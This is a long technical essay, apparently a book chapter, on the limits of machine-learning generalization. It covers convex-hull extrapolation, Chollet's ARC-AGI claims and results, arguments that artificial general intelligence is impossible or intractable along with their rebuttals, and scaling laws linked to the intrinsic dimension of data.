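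With many variables, almost every new point is outside the convex hull of the examples. Suppose the examples are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions. Half of all new points lie more than 0.993 from the centre. A cut through one of these points, at right angles to the line from the centre, separates a thin cap from the rest of the ball. If the cap contains no examples, the hull is entirely on the other side of the cut and the new point is outside it. The cap fits into a ball of radius 0.117, which has a fraction 0.117^100, or about 10^−93, of the full volume. Even a trillion examples would almost certainly leave the cap empty.

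Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, rely on a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. They take it to mean that a new point falls inside the hull once there are more than 2^(D/2)/D examples, or about 10^13 in 100 dimensions. But the theorem is about whether every point in a sample is a corner of the sample's hull. The cap calculation shows that capturing a typical new point takes far more examples than that, which strengthens their conclusion.

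They also tested which kind of dimension matters. When the data lay on a winding curve, with an intrinsic dimension of 1, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve spread through. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding ambient dimensions made no difference. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a low intrinsic dimension doesn't help if the data are curved.

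Real images behaved the same way. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially with the number of pixels used, and was negligible well before all the pixels were included. The researchers then used a network trained on ImageNet to turn each ImageNet photograph into 512 numbers, and kept a random selection of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test photographs were inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share was 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

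Yet such networks classify new photographs well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that falling outside the hull is normal and does not stop a model from working. The first premise of the hull argument is false, and the argument would fail even if images had a high intrinsic dimension.

### Interpolation on a manifold

Other researchers had already found problems with the definition. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) used the hull to separate interpolation from extrapolation, but noted that the test becomes useless once the variables outnumber the examples, because the examples then span only a flat slice of the space and a new point almost never lies in it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) pointed out that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, because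 most of the volume of a high-dimensional set is near its boundary.

*Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images fall outside the hull, but describes the extent as "significant yet limited". This is a reasonable objection to treating all extrapolation alike, because a photograph just outside the hull is very different from one that resembles nothing in the training set.

Defining extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data is misleading for data on a circle. Every point on a circle lies outside the hull of any other points on it, so every new point counts as extrapolation. But with 1,000 evenly spaced examples on a circle of radius 1, no new point on the circle is more than about 0.003 from an example, so a smooth function on the circle is easy to learn. The centre of the circle is inside the hull, so predicting there counts as interpolation, even though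 the examples give no information about it.

Under a better definition, a model interpolates at a new point if there are training examples close enough to it along the manifold that the function changes little between them. Low intrinsic dimension helps here, as it does for nearest-neighbour methods, but at the dimensions estimated for ImageNet even the nearest examples are far away. Networks that do well on photographs must therefore use more than nearby examples, presumably some of the compositional structure of images.

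### Chollet's claim about retrieval

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests, which are puzzles meant to measure how well a system copes with new problems. In the 2025 edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that a trained network is a large curve fitted to data and then frozen. He calls a language model an "interpolative database", in which a prompt points to a location and the model returns the pattern stored there or a blend of nearby patterns.

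Such a model handles variation that its training data covers densely, such as new camera angles in pictures of pets. Chollet calls this local generalization. People can also handle situations unlike any they have met, which he calls extreme generalization. In his example of a moon landing, a network might need millions of trials to learn the right launch parameters, while engineers can work them out from physics and succeed within a few attempts.

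Low intrinsic dimension does not rebut Chollet's argument, because he already assumes it. He attributes deep learning's successes to interpolation on a manifold, and his objection concerns problems where interpolation does not apply, such as sorting a list. He also believes the world is compositional, and his kaleidoscope hypothesis is that a small number of basic elements recombine to produce everything people experience.

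The disagreement is about whether a machine can recombine what it has learned in a new situation. Suppose there are 100 elementary operations and each puzzle applies five of them in a row, giving 10^10 possible rules. A database of finished rules would need an entry for nearly every one. A system that can combine operations needs only the 100 operations and a way to search the combinations.

Chollet also claims that most programs have no equivalent neural network of reasonable size. This conflicts with the theorem that deep networks of manageable size can represent any efficiently computable function at a fixed input length and precision. His additional point that training may never find the network is better supported, since this happens with hidden parities.

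### Results on unfamiliar puzzles

In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the test taker sees three or four pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the unfamiliar rule that links the grids in every pair, and then applies it to a new grid. Chollet says that scaling up language models about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025 raised their scores on the first version of the test only from 0% to around 10%, and that most people would score above 95%.

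The situation changed in late 2024 with systems that reason at length or adjust themselves during the test. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000. Chollet called it the first model to show "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", although he objected to the cost. In 2025 he released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and o3's score fell to the low double digits at reasonable cost. His book predicted that solving it would take something beyond the techniques of the time.

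Chollet (2026) then introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve every game, and in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, analyzed 160 replays in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that models often understood the effect of a single action but misunderstood the game as a whole.

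Part of the problem was the test software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored poorly at first. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), the model did much better when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next and condense long histories. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

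By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported near-perfect scores. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results of that year's open competition, where entries had to run offline.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, at about $200 per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | 76% |
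| 2025 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
| December 2026 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 91% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, also keeping its reasoning | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-3 | 73% |

Chollet can say he was right about the method. He had argued for combining deep learning with a search over programs, and one of the top competition systems works much like that. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write candidate programs for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and test them. On ARC-AGI-3, they try short series of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. The system scored 87% and 76% on the public leaderboards.

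But the same system undermines his broader claim about deep learning. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, so all the learning took place in text that the model wrote. If a language model is only a database of patterns, then such a database can work out the rules of a game it has never seen, provided it can record its intermediate results and consult them again. That fits the earlier result that a hard function becomes learnable when each of its steps is a small problem.

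OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. According to the conjecture, if removing any single link would leave a network connected, then some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. The model could not have retrieved the proof, because nobody had found one. The model may well have combined known techniques, but Chollet's book describes recombination as something language models cannot do.

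These results concern new arrangements of familiar elements. ARC-AGI puzzles are designed to use only basic notions that all people share, and a proof uses established rules of logic. So the structure that counters Chollet's claim is compositional. His claim remains plausible for a model that must answer without first working through the problem.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith have argued since 2019 that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Their first argument, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, was that a general intelligence would have to emulate how people behave in dialogue, and that no mathematical model can capture this behaviour. Their later argument, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, is broader. In simplified form, it runs as follows.

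1. Artificial general intelligence requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is complex.
6. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

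They compare the conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. The 2025 edition keeps the core argument. A complex system, in their sense, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no stable phase space, meaning that the set of variables needed to describe it keeps changing. Past examples are then of little use for predicting a future that depends on different variables.

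Landgrebe and Smith (2026) state this in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the starting sum. But the typical player loses about 5% a round and ends up with about half a percent of the starting sum.

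The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model, because anyone who watches a few dozen rounds can infer the two multipliers and calculate the distribution of wealth at any later time. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which they think lack recurring patterns. Their conclusion therefore depends on this lack of patterns and does not follow from non-ergodicity alone.

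Landgrebe and Smith also reply to two common objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They answer, correctly, that this theorem covers a fixed function on a bounded domain and does not guarantee that training will find the right parameters. The second is that a computer could in principle simulate the brain, since the brain is a physical system. As materialists, they accept that premise, but they answer that nobody could measure the state of the brain's roughly 10^26 particles, and that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one brain's history.

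### Rapaport's replies

The computer scientist William Rapaport accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematical method can model complex systems from the stronger claim that no method ever could. The evidence supports only the first claim, which is too weak for the argument.

Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem as a model of mathematical impossibility. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They appeal to the difficulty of past attempts and to the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. They also say that a solution would need a greater advance than the invention of calculus, but people before calculus could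 not have foreseen that advance either.

His objection to the second premise seems to me the more damaging one, because it would hold even if perfect models were impossible.

Emulation copies how a system works inside, whereas simulation only has to produce similar behaviour. To be useful, a general intelligence only has to fall within the range of human ability, and people misread puns and emergencies too. Rapaport compares the demand for perfect emulation to insisting that the only way to the moon is by ladder and then proving that no ladder is long enough.

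He adds that a model must leave things out to be useful. Tracking every atom of gas would not help a balloonist fly better. Landgrebe and Smith object that approximate models of complex systems drift exponentially far from reality. That is a serious problem for a long forecast made in one go, but less so for an agent that keeps observing its surroundings. If an error of 0.001 doubles at every step, it reaches about 1 after ten steps. An agent that checks its surroundings every five steps keeps the error to about 0.03 or less.

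The engineers of current systems also did not follow the route in the second premise, since they trained language models on text without first writing down a model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are partial models of a complex system, but they argue that high benchmark scores often reflect leaked test questions. They are right about some benchmarks. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, which found flawed tests or descriptions in 59% of them. They concede that bad benchmarks do not prove their thesis.

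They do predict that tests with new and continually renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". The prediction failed on two examples of such material, the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 and a previously unproved conjecture.

### When conditions change

These replies don't answer one part of Landgrebe and Smith's case. The guarantees of learning theory assume that the data a model receives in use come from the same source as its training data. When the sources differ, researchers call it distribution shift.

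Some shifts between training and use do limited harm. If the right answer to each input stays the same and no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in training, a model with a 1% error rate on its training source has an error rate of at most 10% in use. But there is no such limit if some inputs never occurred in training, and if the right answers themselves change, even a model that made no errors can become wrong.

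Low intrinsic dimension does not help a learner when new data come from a region its training examples missed. If the data lie on a line and all the examples come from its left half, the learner has no information about the right half, even though the dimension is 1. Structure that stays the same in both regions does help. For example, the law of gravity fitted to falling objects on Earth also holds on the moon. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* tries to find such structure by training on several sources and penalizing differences in error between them, which favours relationships that hold in all of them.

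The other remedy is to keep learning. Landgrebe and Smith say that people respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They also hold that people are purely physical, so some physical system can evidently draw on its past to cope with change. Chollet makes the related point that no intelligence could handle a future that had nothing in common with the past.

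How far machines can do the same is still partly an open question. Astra worked out games it had never seen, but each game's rules stayed the same while it played. The rules of markets and politics can change as people take part, often because participants respond to one another's predictions, so success at the games is only weak evidence that a machine would succeed there.

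## The argument that learning human-like behaviour is computationally intractable

Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can build a mathematical model of human behaviour. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) instead accept that the mind works by computation, and so that some program behaves as people do. But they argue that no learner could find such a program, or even a very poor imitation of it, in a realistic amount of time. They support this with a proof of what they call the Ingenia theorem.

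### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like system by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples as the method needs. Each pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both encoded as strings of bits. The data contain no errors or bias. Ingenia can use any learning method for free, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that the target program can run quickly, so any difficulty lies in finding it.

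Let ℓ be the number of bits in a situation. In each situation, some of the possible behaviours count as human-like. Ingenia has to find a program of at most K bits for which

probability of a human-like behaviour ≥ chance + ε,

where chance is the score of random guessing, the share of all possible behaviours that are human-like. The method may fail on most attempts, as long as it succeeds with a probability of at least δ. Both ε and δ can be tiny, but they must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/ℓ as situations get longer.

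Suppose ℓ is 1,000 and both quantities are 1/ℓ², or one in a million. If every situation has two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, the method passes when one run in a million produces a program that is right 50.0001% of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low to get a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They reason that if Ingenia's task is intractable, the real task, with messy data and a higher standard, must be harder still. A problem is intractable if no method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of ℓ.

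### Telling a perfect rule from noise

The proof relies on the hardness of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of ℓ bits, each with a yes-or-no label, and the task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of at most k bits, however slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin. For strings of 1,000 bits, the advantage over 50% permitted in the second case can be as small as 10^−151.

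This sounds easy because the cases are so different, and it would be if someone supplied the right program to test. Without that program, a long search that finds nothing could mean either that no such program exists or that the search has not reached it yet. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, settling a question open for three decades. A fast method for solving it would give fast randomized methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

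### The proof

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method that meets the low bar. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance source with a size limit of k bits. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. Chance is then 50%.
2. Run Ingenia's method on examples from the source to get a program.
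3. Test the program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best program, because the method may succeed on only a small share of its runs.
5. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly beat 50%. If the labels are noise to every program within the size limit, a run can appear to beat 50% only by chance, and a large enough test makes that rare. With the figures above, seven million runs give a 99.9% chance of at least one success, and telling 50.0001% from 50% takes tens of trillions of fresh examples per run. These numbers are huge, but they grow only as fixed powers of ℓ, so the procedure counts as fast. It would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, and if that is impossible, Ingenia's method cannot exist.

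### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that no real system can have solved the learning problem, because every such system comes either from a fast method or from a slow one that its engineers cut short. They call such a system a decoy, which will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" however impressive it looks. The same applies, they argue, to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because these also have to cope with an unlimited range of situations. Assembling a mind from separately built parts would not help in their view, since a fast way to make and join the parts would be a fast way to make the whole. They conclude that if a system seems very human-like, the tests were not critical enough.

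They draw this conclusion mainly to warn cognitive scientists against treating AI systems as models of the mind. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the warning for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that the Sun will die before anyone creates artificial general intelligence by machine learning, and that careful tests or common-sense questions are enough to expose the decoys. In a preprint they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition in any reliable way, and in the journal that the systems cannot "realistically" do so across domains. A footnote in the preprint allows that a system may mimic people on narrow, well-defined tasks. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the article, van Rooij goes further, saying that even with astronomical resources AI systems "won't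 even be able to get close".

Several of these statements would not follow from the theorem even if it did apply to human behaviour. NP-hardness concerns how computing time grows with ℓ. It gives no time for any particular length, so it cannot show that the Sun will die before the computation finishes. A system can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and still behave like a person. There are about 10^301 situations of 1,000 bits, so a person or system that is right in 99% of them is wrong in about 10^299.

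Van Rooij and colleagues also state that existing systems miss the theorem's own low standard, which is very hard to believe. Suppose a reply is 100 bits long and a million different replies would be acceptable. Random bits would then give an acceptable reply with probability about 8 × 10^−25. A chatbot that answered sensibly once in a thousand attempts would beat chance by a factor of about 10^21, and current chatbots do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems differed from people in speech recognition and language comprehension, but an imperfect imitation can still be far above chance.

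### One distribution or all of them

The main objection is that the proof changes the source of the examples. In the description of Ingenia's task, the examples are human behaviour, but in step 1 of the proof they come from an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance source, which has nothing to do with people. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out this switch in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

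If Ingenia's method works only on human behaviour, Step 2 gives it examples of a kind it was never meant for, and it returns a useless program. The procedure then answers "chance" even when a perfect rule exists, so it fails to solve Perfect-vs-Chance and no contradiction arises. The proof rules out only a method that works on every source from which a fast program can draw samples. The original paper's appendix requires such a method, since it has to succeed "regardless of the distribution".

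Guerzhoy argues that the proof is sound with that requirement, but that AI-by-Learning then becomes the task of learning anything an efficient process can generate, which is not what its name suggests. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned efficiently.

The proof's only restriction on the source is that a fast program can sample from it. This does not bring the source much closer to human behaviour, since a source that produces ungrammatical strings or illegal chess moves could also satisfy it. The proof uses none of the extensive structure of real human behaviour.

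The proof uses nothing specific to people, so it would work as well for any other task. If "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "the correct label of an ImageNet photograph", the same argument implies that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. Guerzhoy's other example answers the possible objection that ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, whereas the theorem concerns growth with ℓ. The task is to tell pictures with an average brightness below 128, on a scale of 0 to 255, from brighter ones. Computing one average gives the answer at any picture size, and the rule can be learned from a few examples.

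The footnote about narrow tasks does not resolve this problem either. The task in the proof is to give a yes-or-no answer for each string, which is narrower than sorting photographs into a thousand categories. If the theorem applied to a particular task just because it involves learning from examples, it would apply most directly to narrow tasks.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a confusion about SAT, the problem of deciding whether on-off variables can be set so that every condition in a formula holds. SAT is NP-complete, but that does not make a particular formula hard. For example, formulas in which each condition involves at most two variables can always be solved quickly. Showing that a formula is hard requires examining that formula, and van Rooij and colleagues did not examine human behaviour.

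The same gap undermines their claim to a lower bound. They made Ingenia's task easier than the real one by supplying perfect data and setting a low standard for success, but harder by requiring a method that works for every efficient source. Nobody has shown that the first change outweighs the second.

### The limit on program size

Hirahara's proof suggests a further limit, which concerns K. In the "perfect" case of his construction, the hidden rule is linear, so the label is the parity of some hidden subset of the bits. Hirahara notes that it is then easy to find a rule that fits the examples using Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. The hard part is deciding whether a short enough program can express the rule.

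A program for a parity rule on ℓ bits needs only about ℓ bits, because a list of ℓ bits can mark which positions count. If the size limit were comfortably above ℓ, a learner could run Gaussian elimination, test the result on fresh examples and answer correctly every time. So the hard cases of Hirahara's problem all have a program size limit below roughly ℓ bits, the length of one situation's description.

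Real networks are far from this regime. An ImageNet photograph at eight bits per value takes about 1.2 million bits, while a network with 25 million 32-bit parameters takes 800 million. As van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge, Ingenia can also buy more memory, which would take the problem outside the range where Hirahara proved it hard.

The result on cryptographic functions removes the theorem's size limit, but it needs the stronger assumption that secure cryptography exists. Nobody has removed the limit by assuming only that NP problems are hard, and Hirahara describes evidence that the usual kinds of proof cannot do so. By contrast, Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* gives an efficient method for predicting any sequence that an efficient random process generates. The method assumes that one can compute the length of the shortest program that prints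 a given string within a time limit, which is probably not feasible because secure cryptography would rule it out.

### What a repair would need

A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, because nobody can reduce a mathematical problem to an undefined one. One could instead try to show that human behaviour is varied enough to amount to an arbitrary source. Guerzhoy thinks such a result would be very interesting, but the paper does not contain it.

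A more promising way to repair the argument would be to find one part of human behaviour that cannot be learned. People can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, so records of their behaviour might contain functions that no learner can find. Guerzhoy replies first that people have little working memory and would need pen and paper for such a calculation. If the data includes their written steps, learning becomes much easier, and if someone removes those steps, the problem becomes artificial. Predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key is impossible, for instance, but that has no bearing on intelligence. His second reply is that people may only ever execute algorithms already written down as code, or close variants of them. A learner that has seen the code would not need to infer the algorithm from its outputs.

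This does not settle the matter, because people do many things that they cannot explain and that nobody has programmed. Guerzhoy acknowledges that no program yet behaves like a person in general. But a critic would have to show that one of these skills is unlearnable and that lacking it would matter.

A repair would also have to deal with inductive bias. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any method, which makes an impossibility proof very difficult for a single fixed source. One such method ignores the data and prints the correct program. It is extremely fast, and the program exists by their own assumption about the mind. Nobody knows that program, so the method is useless in practice, but it shows that a theorem about one source is false unless it limits what the learner can know in advance.

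A useful learner starts with some assumptions about the problem but does not already know the answer. Convolutional networks, for example, have built-in assumptions that suit photographs, so they learn from photographs far more easily than a blind search would. It is not known whether any feasible set of assumptions suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find one, and he does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

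The critique appeared in 2024. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists it as published in the same journal as the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest's 2026 article cites the theorem as established and does not discuss the critique.

### Evolution

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument addressed to people who think the mind is physical. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced organisms that use language. Suppose producing such organisms is intractable unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps one we observe only because we would not exist otherwise. Guerzhoy finds the second option so implausible that he would rather doubt the usual belief that P and NP differ.

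A simpler reply, which fits his own point about SAT, is that a problem can be hard in general but easy in the case that matters. Evolution only had to produce minds of a certain size in a certain world, and it cannot have done so by blind search. Life has existed for about 10^17 seconds. Testing one program per second for each of Earth's roughly 10^50 atoms over that time would have covered about 10^67 of the 10^301 programs that are 1,000 bits long.

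Evolution counts against the abstract's broader statement that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", but it does not contradict the Ingenia theorem, because it did not learn from a list of human situations and behaviours. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution had resources that engineers lack, but that would be a claim about the amount of resources needed, and they would have to estimate that amount to support it.

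### Computation in place of examples

The argument has the same form as the curse-of-dimensionality argument. Stone proved that for any learner, some smooth function needs exponentially many examples. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that for any efficient learner, there is some efficient source it fails to learn. In both cases the critic applies a worst-case result to a particular task without showing that the task is among the hard ones. The Ingenia theorem is closer to the real world than the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect, because it considers only sources that a fast program could produce, while the no-free-lunch theorem covers every possible function.

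The two results differ in what the learner runs out of:

| | Stone's rate | Ingenia theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over | All functions of a given smoothness | All sources that a fast program can sample |
| Scarce resource | Examples | Computing time |
| Effect of an unlimited computer | None | The obstacle disappears |
| Unproven assumption | None | NP problems have no fast randomized solution |

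Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up would use astronomical amounts of resources "such as time and number of samples". The theorem does not support the claim about samples. When a program makes no mistakes on its examples, a tighter form of the compression bound applies, and its error on new ones is almost certainly no more than about (bits × ln 2) / examples. A program of up to a million bits that correctly predicts 35 million yes-or-no examples therefore almost certainly has an error of at most about 2%, however long the situations are. With an unlimited computer, Ingenia could try every program of that size and keep one that fits the examples. The number of examples would be practical, but the search would cover about 2^1,000,000 programs.

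Low intrinsic dimension therefore does not rebut this theorem. It reduces the number of examples a learner needs, but the obstacle is the search for a function that fits them. Structure helps only if it guides that search, and hidden parities lack such structure.

The theorem does defeat one common argument for AI, which is that because the mind is a computation, some program reproduces it, and a general-purpose learner with enough data and computing power is bound to find that program. The existence of a short, fast program does not guarantee that anyone can find it efficiently, even with perfect data. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that those who call human-level AI inevitable need a further argument, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. That further argument has to come from evidence about the structure of human behaviour and how well actual learning methods exploit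 it.

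## Whether the dimension of data sets the rate of improvement with scale

Scaling laws give the most precise measurements of how well real networks exploit the structure of their data. If a network with N parameters has loss L(N), the usual form is

L(N) − L₀ = c·N^(−α),

where c is a constant, α is the scaling exponent and L₀ is a floor that no network can get below. Text has a floor because nobody can be certain which word comes next. Even a model that gave every possible next word its true probability would have a loss equal to the entropy of the text, which measures that uncertainty. Only the loss above the floor, the reducible loss, can shrink, and halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters.

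Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that the intrinsic dimension of the data determines the scaling exponent α.

### One linear piece per cell

Their argument applies the cell count behind the curse of dimensionality to parameters instead of examples. Suppose the data fill a d-dimensional set, and the network divides it into cells of side h and uses a separate simple formula in each. There are about h^(−d) cells, so N parameters allow cells of side N^(−1/d). Using a constant in each cell gives a squared error of about h², or N^(−2/d), as in the derivation of Stone's rate.

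Many networks do better than that, because they consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such networks fit a sloping linear piece in each cell. If the target function is smooth, a linear piece misses only its curvature, so the prediction is off by about h² and the squared error is about h⁴. This gives

L(N) − L₀ ∝ N^(−4/d), or α ≈ 4/d.

The same exponent applies to the cross-entropy loss of language models, which is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next word). Near its minimum, this loss grows as the square of the error in the probabilities.

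The 4 comes from assuming smoothness s = 2, since the general rate for parameters is N^(−2s/d). The derivation gives only an upper limit on the loss. A network can learn a function faster if the function has helpful structure, so Sharma and Kaplan's full claim is that α is at least 4/d, with equality for functions that have no special structure.

### Tests on artificial data, images and text

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the formula on data they could control. They trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher", a network with random parameters whose output depended on 2 to 19 input values. The supply of examples was unlimited, so only the students' size limited their performance. The researchers measured α from the students' losses, and d by applying TwoNN to 12,000 vectors from each student's final hidden layer. Across the whole range, 4/α was almost equal to d.

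They also built teachers that summed two separate functions, one of three inputs and one of six. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two parts' dimensions, but 4/α matched the dimension of the larger part alone, because a network can learn the parts separately. This agrees with Schmidt-Hieber's theorem that the hardest step of a composition determines the rate of improvement, and it shows that the dimension of the whole dataset can be the wrong number for predicting that rate.

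A simple convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs also fitted the formula well. For stronger networks, Sharma and Kaplan cite an exponent of about 0.5 and a final-layer dimension of about 8, which fit the formula exactly. However, that dimension was measured in the trained network's final layer, not in the photographs themselves. With the neighbour-based estimate for the raw pixels, about 27, the formula would predict an exponent of only 0.15.

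For language, the equality α = 4/d failed, and only the inequality α ≥ 4/d held. Published measurements put α at about 0.076 for GPT-type models, so the equality would imply a dimension of 4/0.076, or about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90, using 10,000 last-token vectors from a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

The inequality is a weak test here because almost any positive exponent would have passed. Neighbour-based methods usually underestimate high dimensions, so the true d could be far above 90 and 4/d could be anywhere below 0.044. Sharma and Kaplan list possible reasons for the gap, including special structure in the data and the way these models mix information from different layers. They also estimate a dimension of about 7 from the 1,024 tokens of a single passage, and conclude that one number may not describe the data well.

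### The cost of a small exponent

The exponent 0.076 describes the whole loss, with no floor subtracted, and it differs greatly from the exponent of the reducible loss. If 0.076 applied to the reducible loss alone, halving that loss would take 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, times as many parameters.

Suppose three models, each eight times the size of the one before, have losses of 2.8, 2.4 and 2.2. If the floor is 2.0, the reducible loss halves at each step, so the exponent α is 1/3. If we ignore the floor, the first step gives an exponent of 0.074 and the second 0.042.

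The floor is probably not the only reason for the low figure. In this example the exponent of the whole loss falls as the models grow, whereas Sharma and Kaplan cite a steady power law over at least five orders of magnitude. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the large models behind the 0.076 had too little training data for their size. It treats the exponent from Chinchilla, a later family of models with a better balance of size and data, as a more meaningful measure of geometry. It also uses d = 2/α, which corresponds to s = 1.

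| Measurement | α for parameters | Parameters to halve the fitted loss | d if α = 4/d | d if α = 2/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-type models, whole loss | 0.076 | 9,000 times | 53 | 26 |
| Pythia models, whole loss | 0.083 | 4,200 times | 48 | 24 |
| Chinchilla models, loss above a fitted floor | 0.35 | 7 times | 11 | 6 |

The implied dimension of language therefore runs from 6 to 53, depending on the models, the treatment of the floor and the assumed smoothness.

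### Where dimension enters

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, distinguish two regimes in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) to work out when dimension should matter.

In the variance-limited regime, extra data or width only averages out random fluctuations. For example, a network with about 1,000 parameters and far more training examples is already near the best it can do, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The gap between a very wide network trained on only about 100 examples and an infinitely wide one shrinks as 1/width. The exponent is 1 whatever the data, and the team's measurements on several datasets and types of network agreed with this.

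In the resolution-limited regime, the scarce resource is the one that grows, as when a huge network gets more examples or a small network with unlimited examples gets more parameters. The additions divide the manifold more finely, and the distance from a new input to its nearest example shrinks as n^(−1/d). The exponent depends on d only in this regime, which Bahri and colleagues consider closer to how people train networks in practice.

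Their teacher-student experiments gave an exponent of 4/d for the number of training examples as well as the number of parameters, but they describe the relationship on standard image datasets as "less clear". Merging the classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories did not change the exponent, whereas adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels. That favours an explanation based on the data, though not specifically on its dimension, because noise also hides detail in the images.

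### Skills in order of frequency

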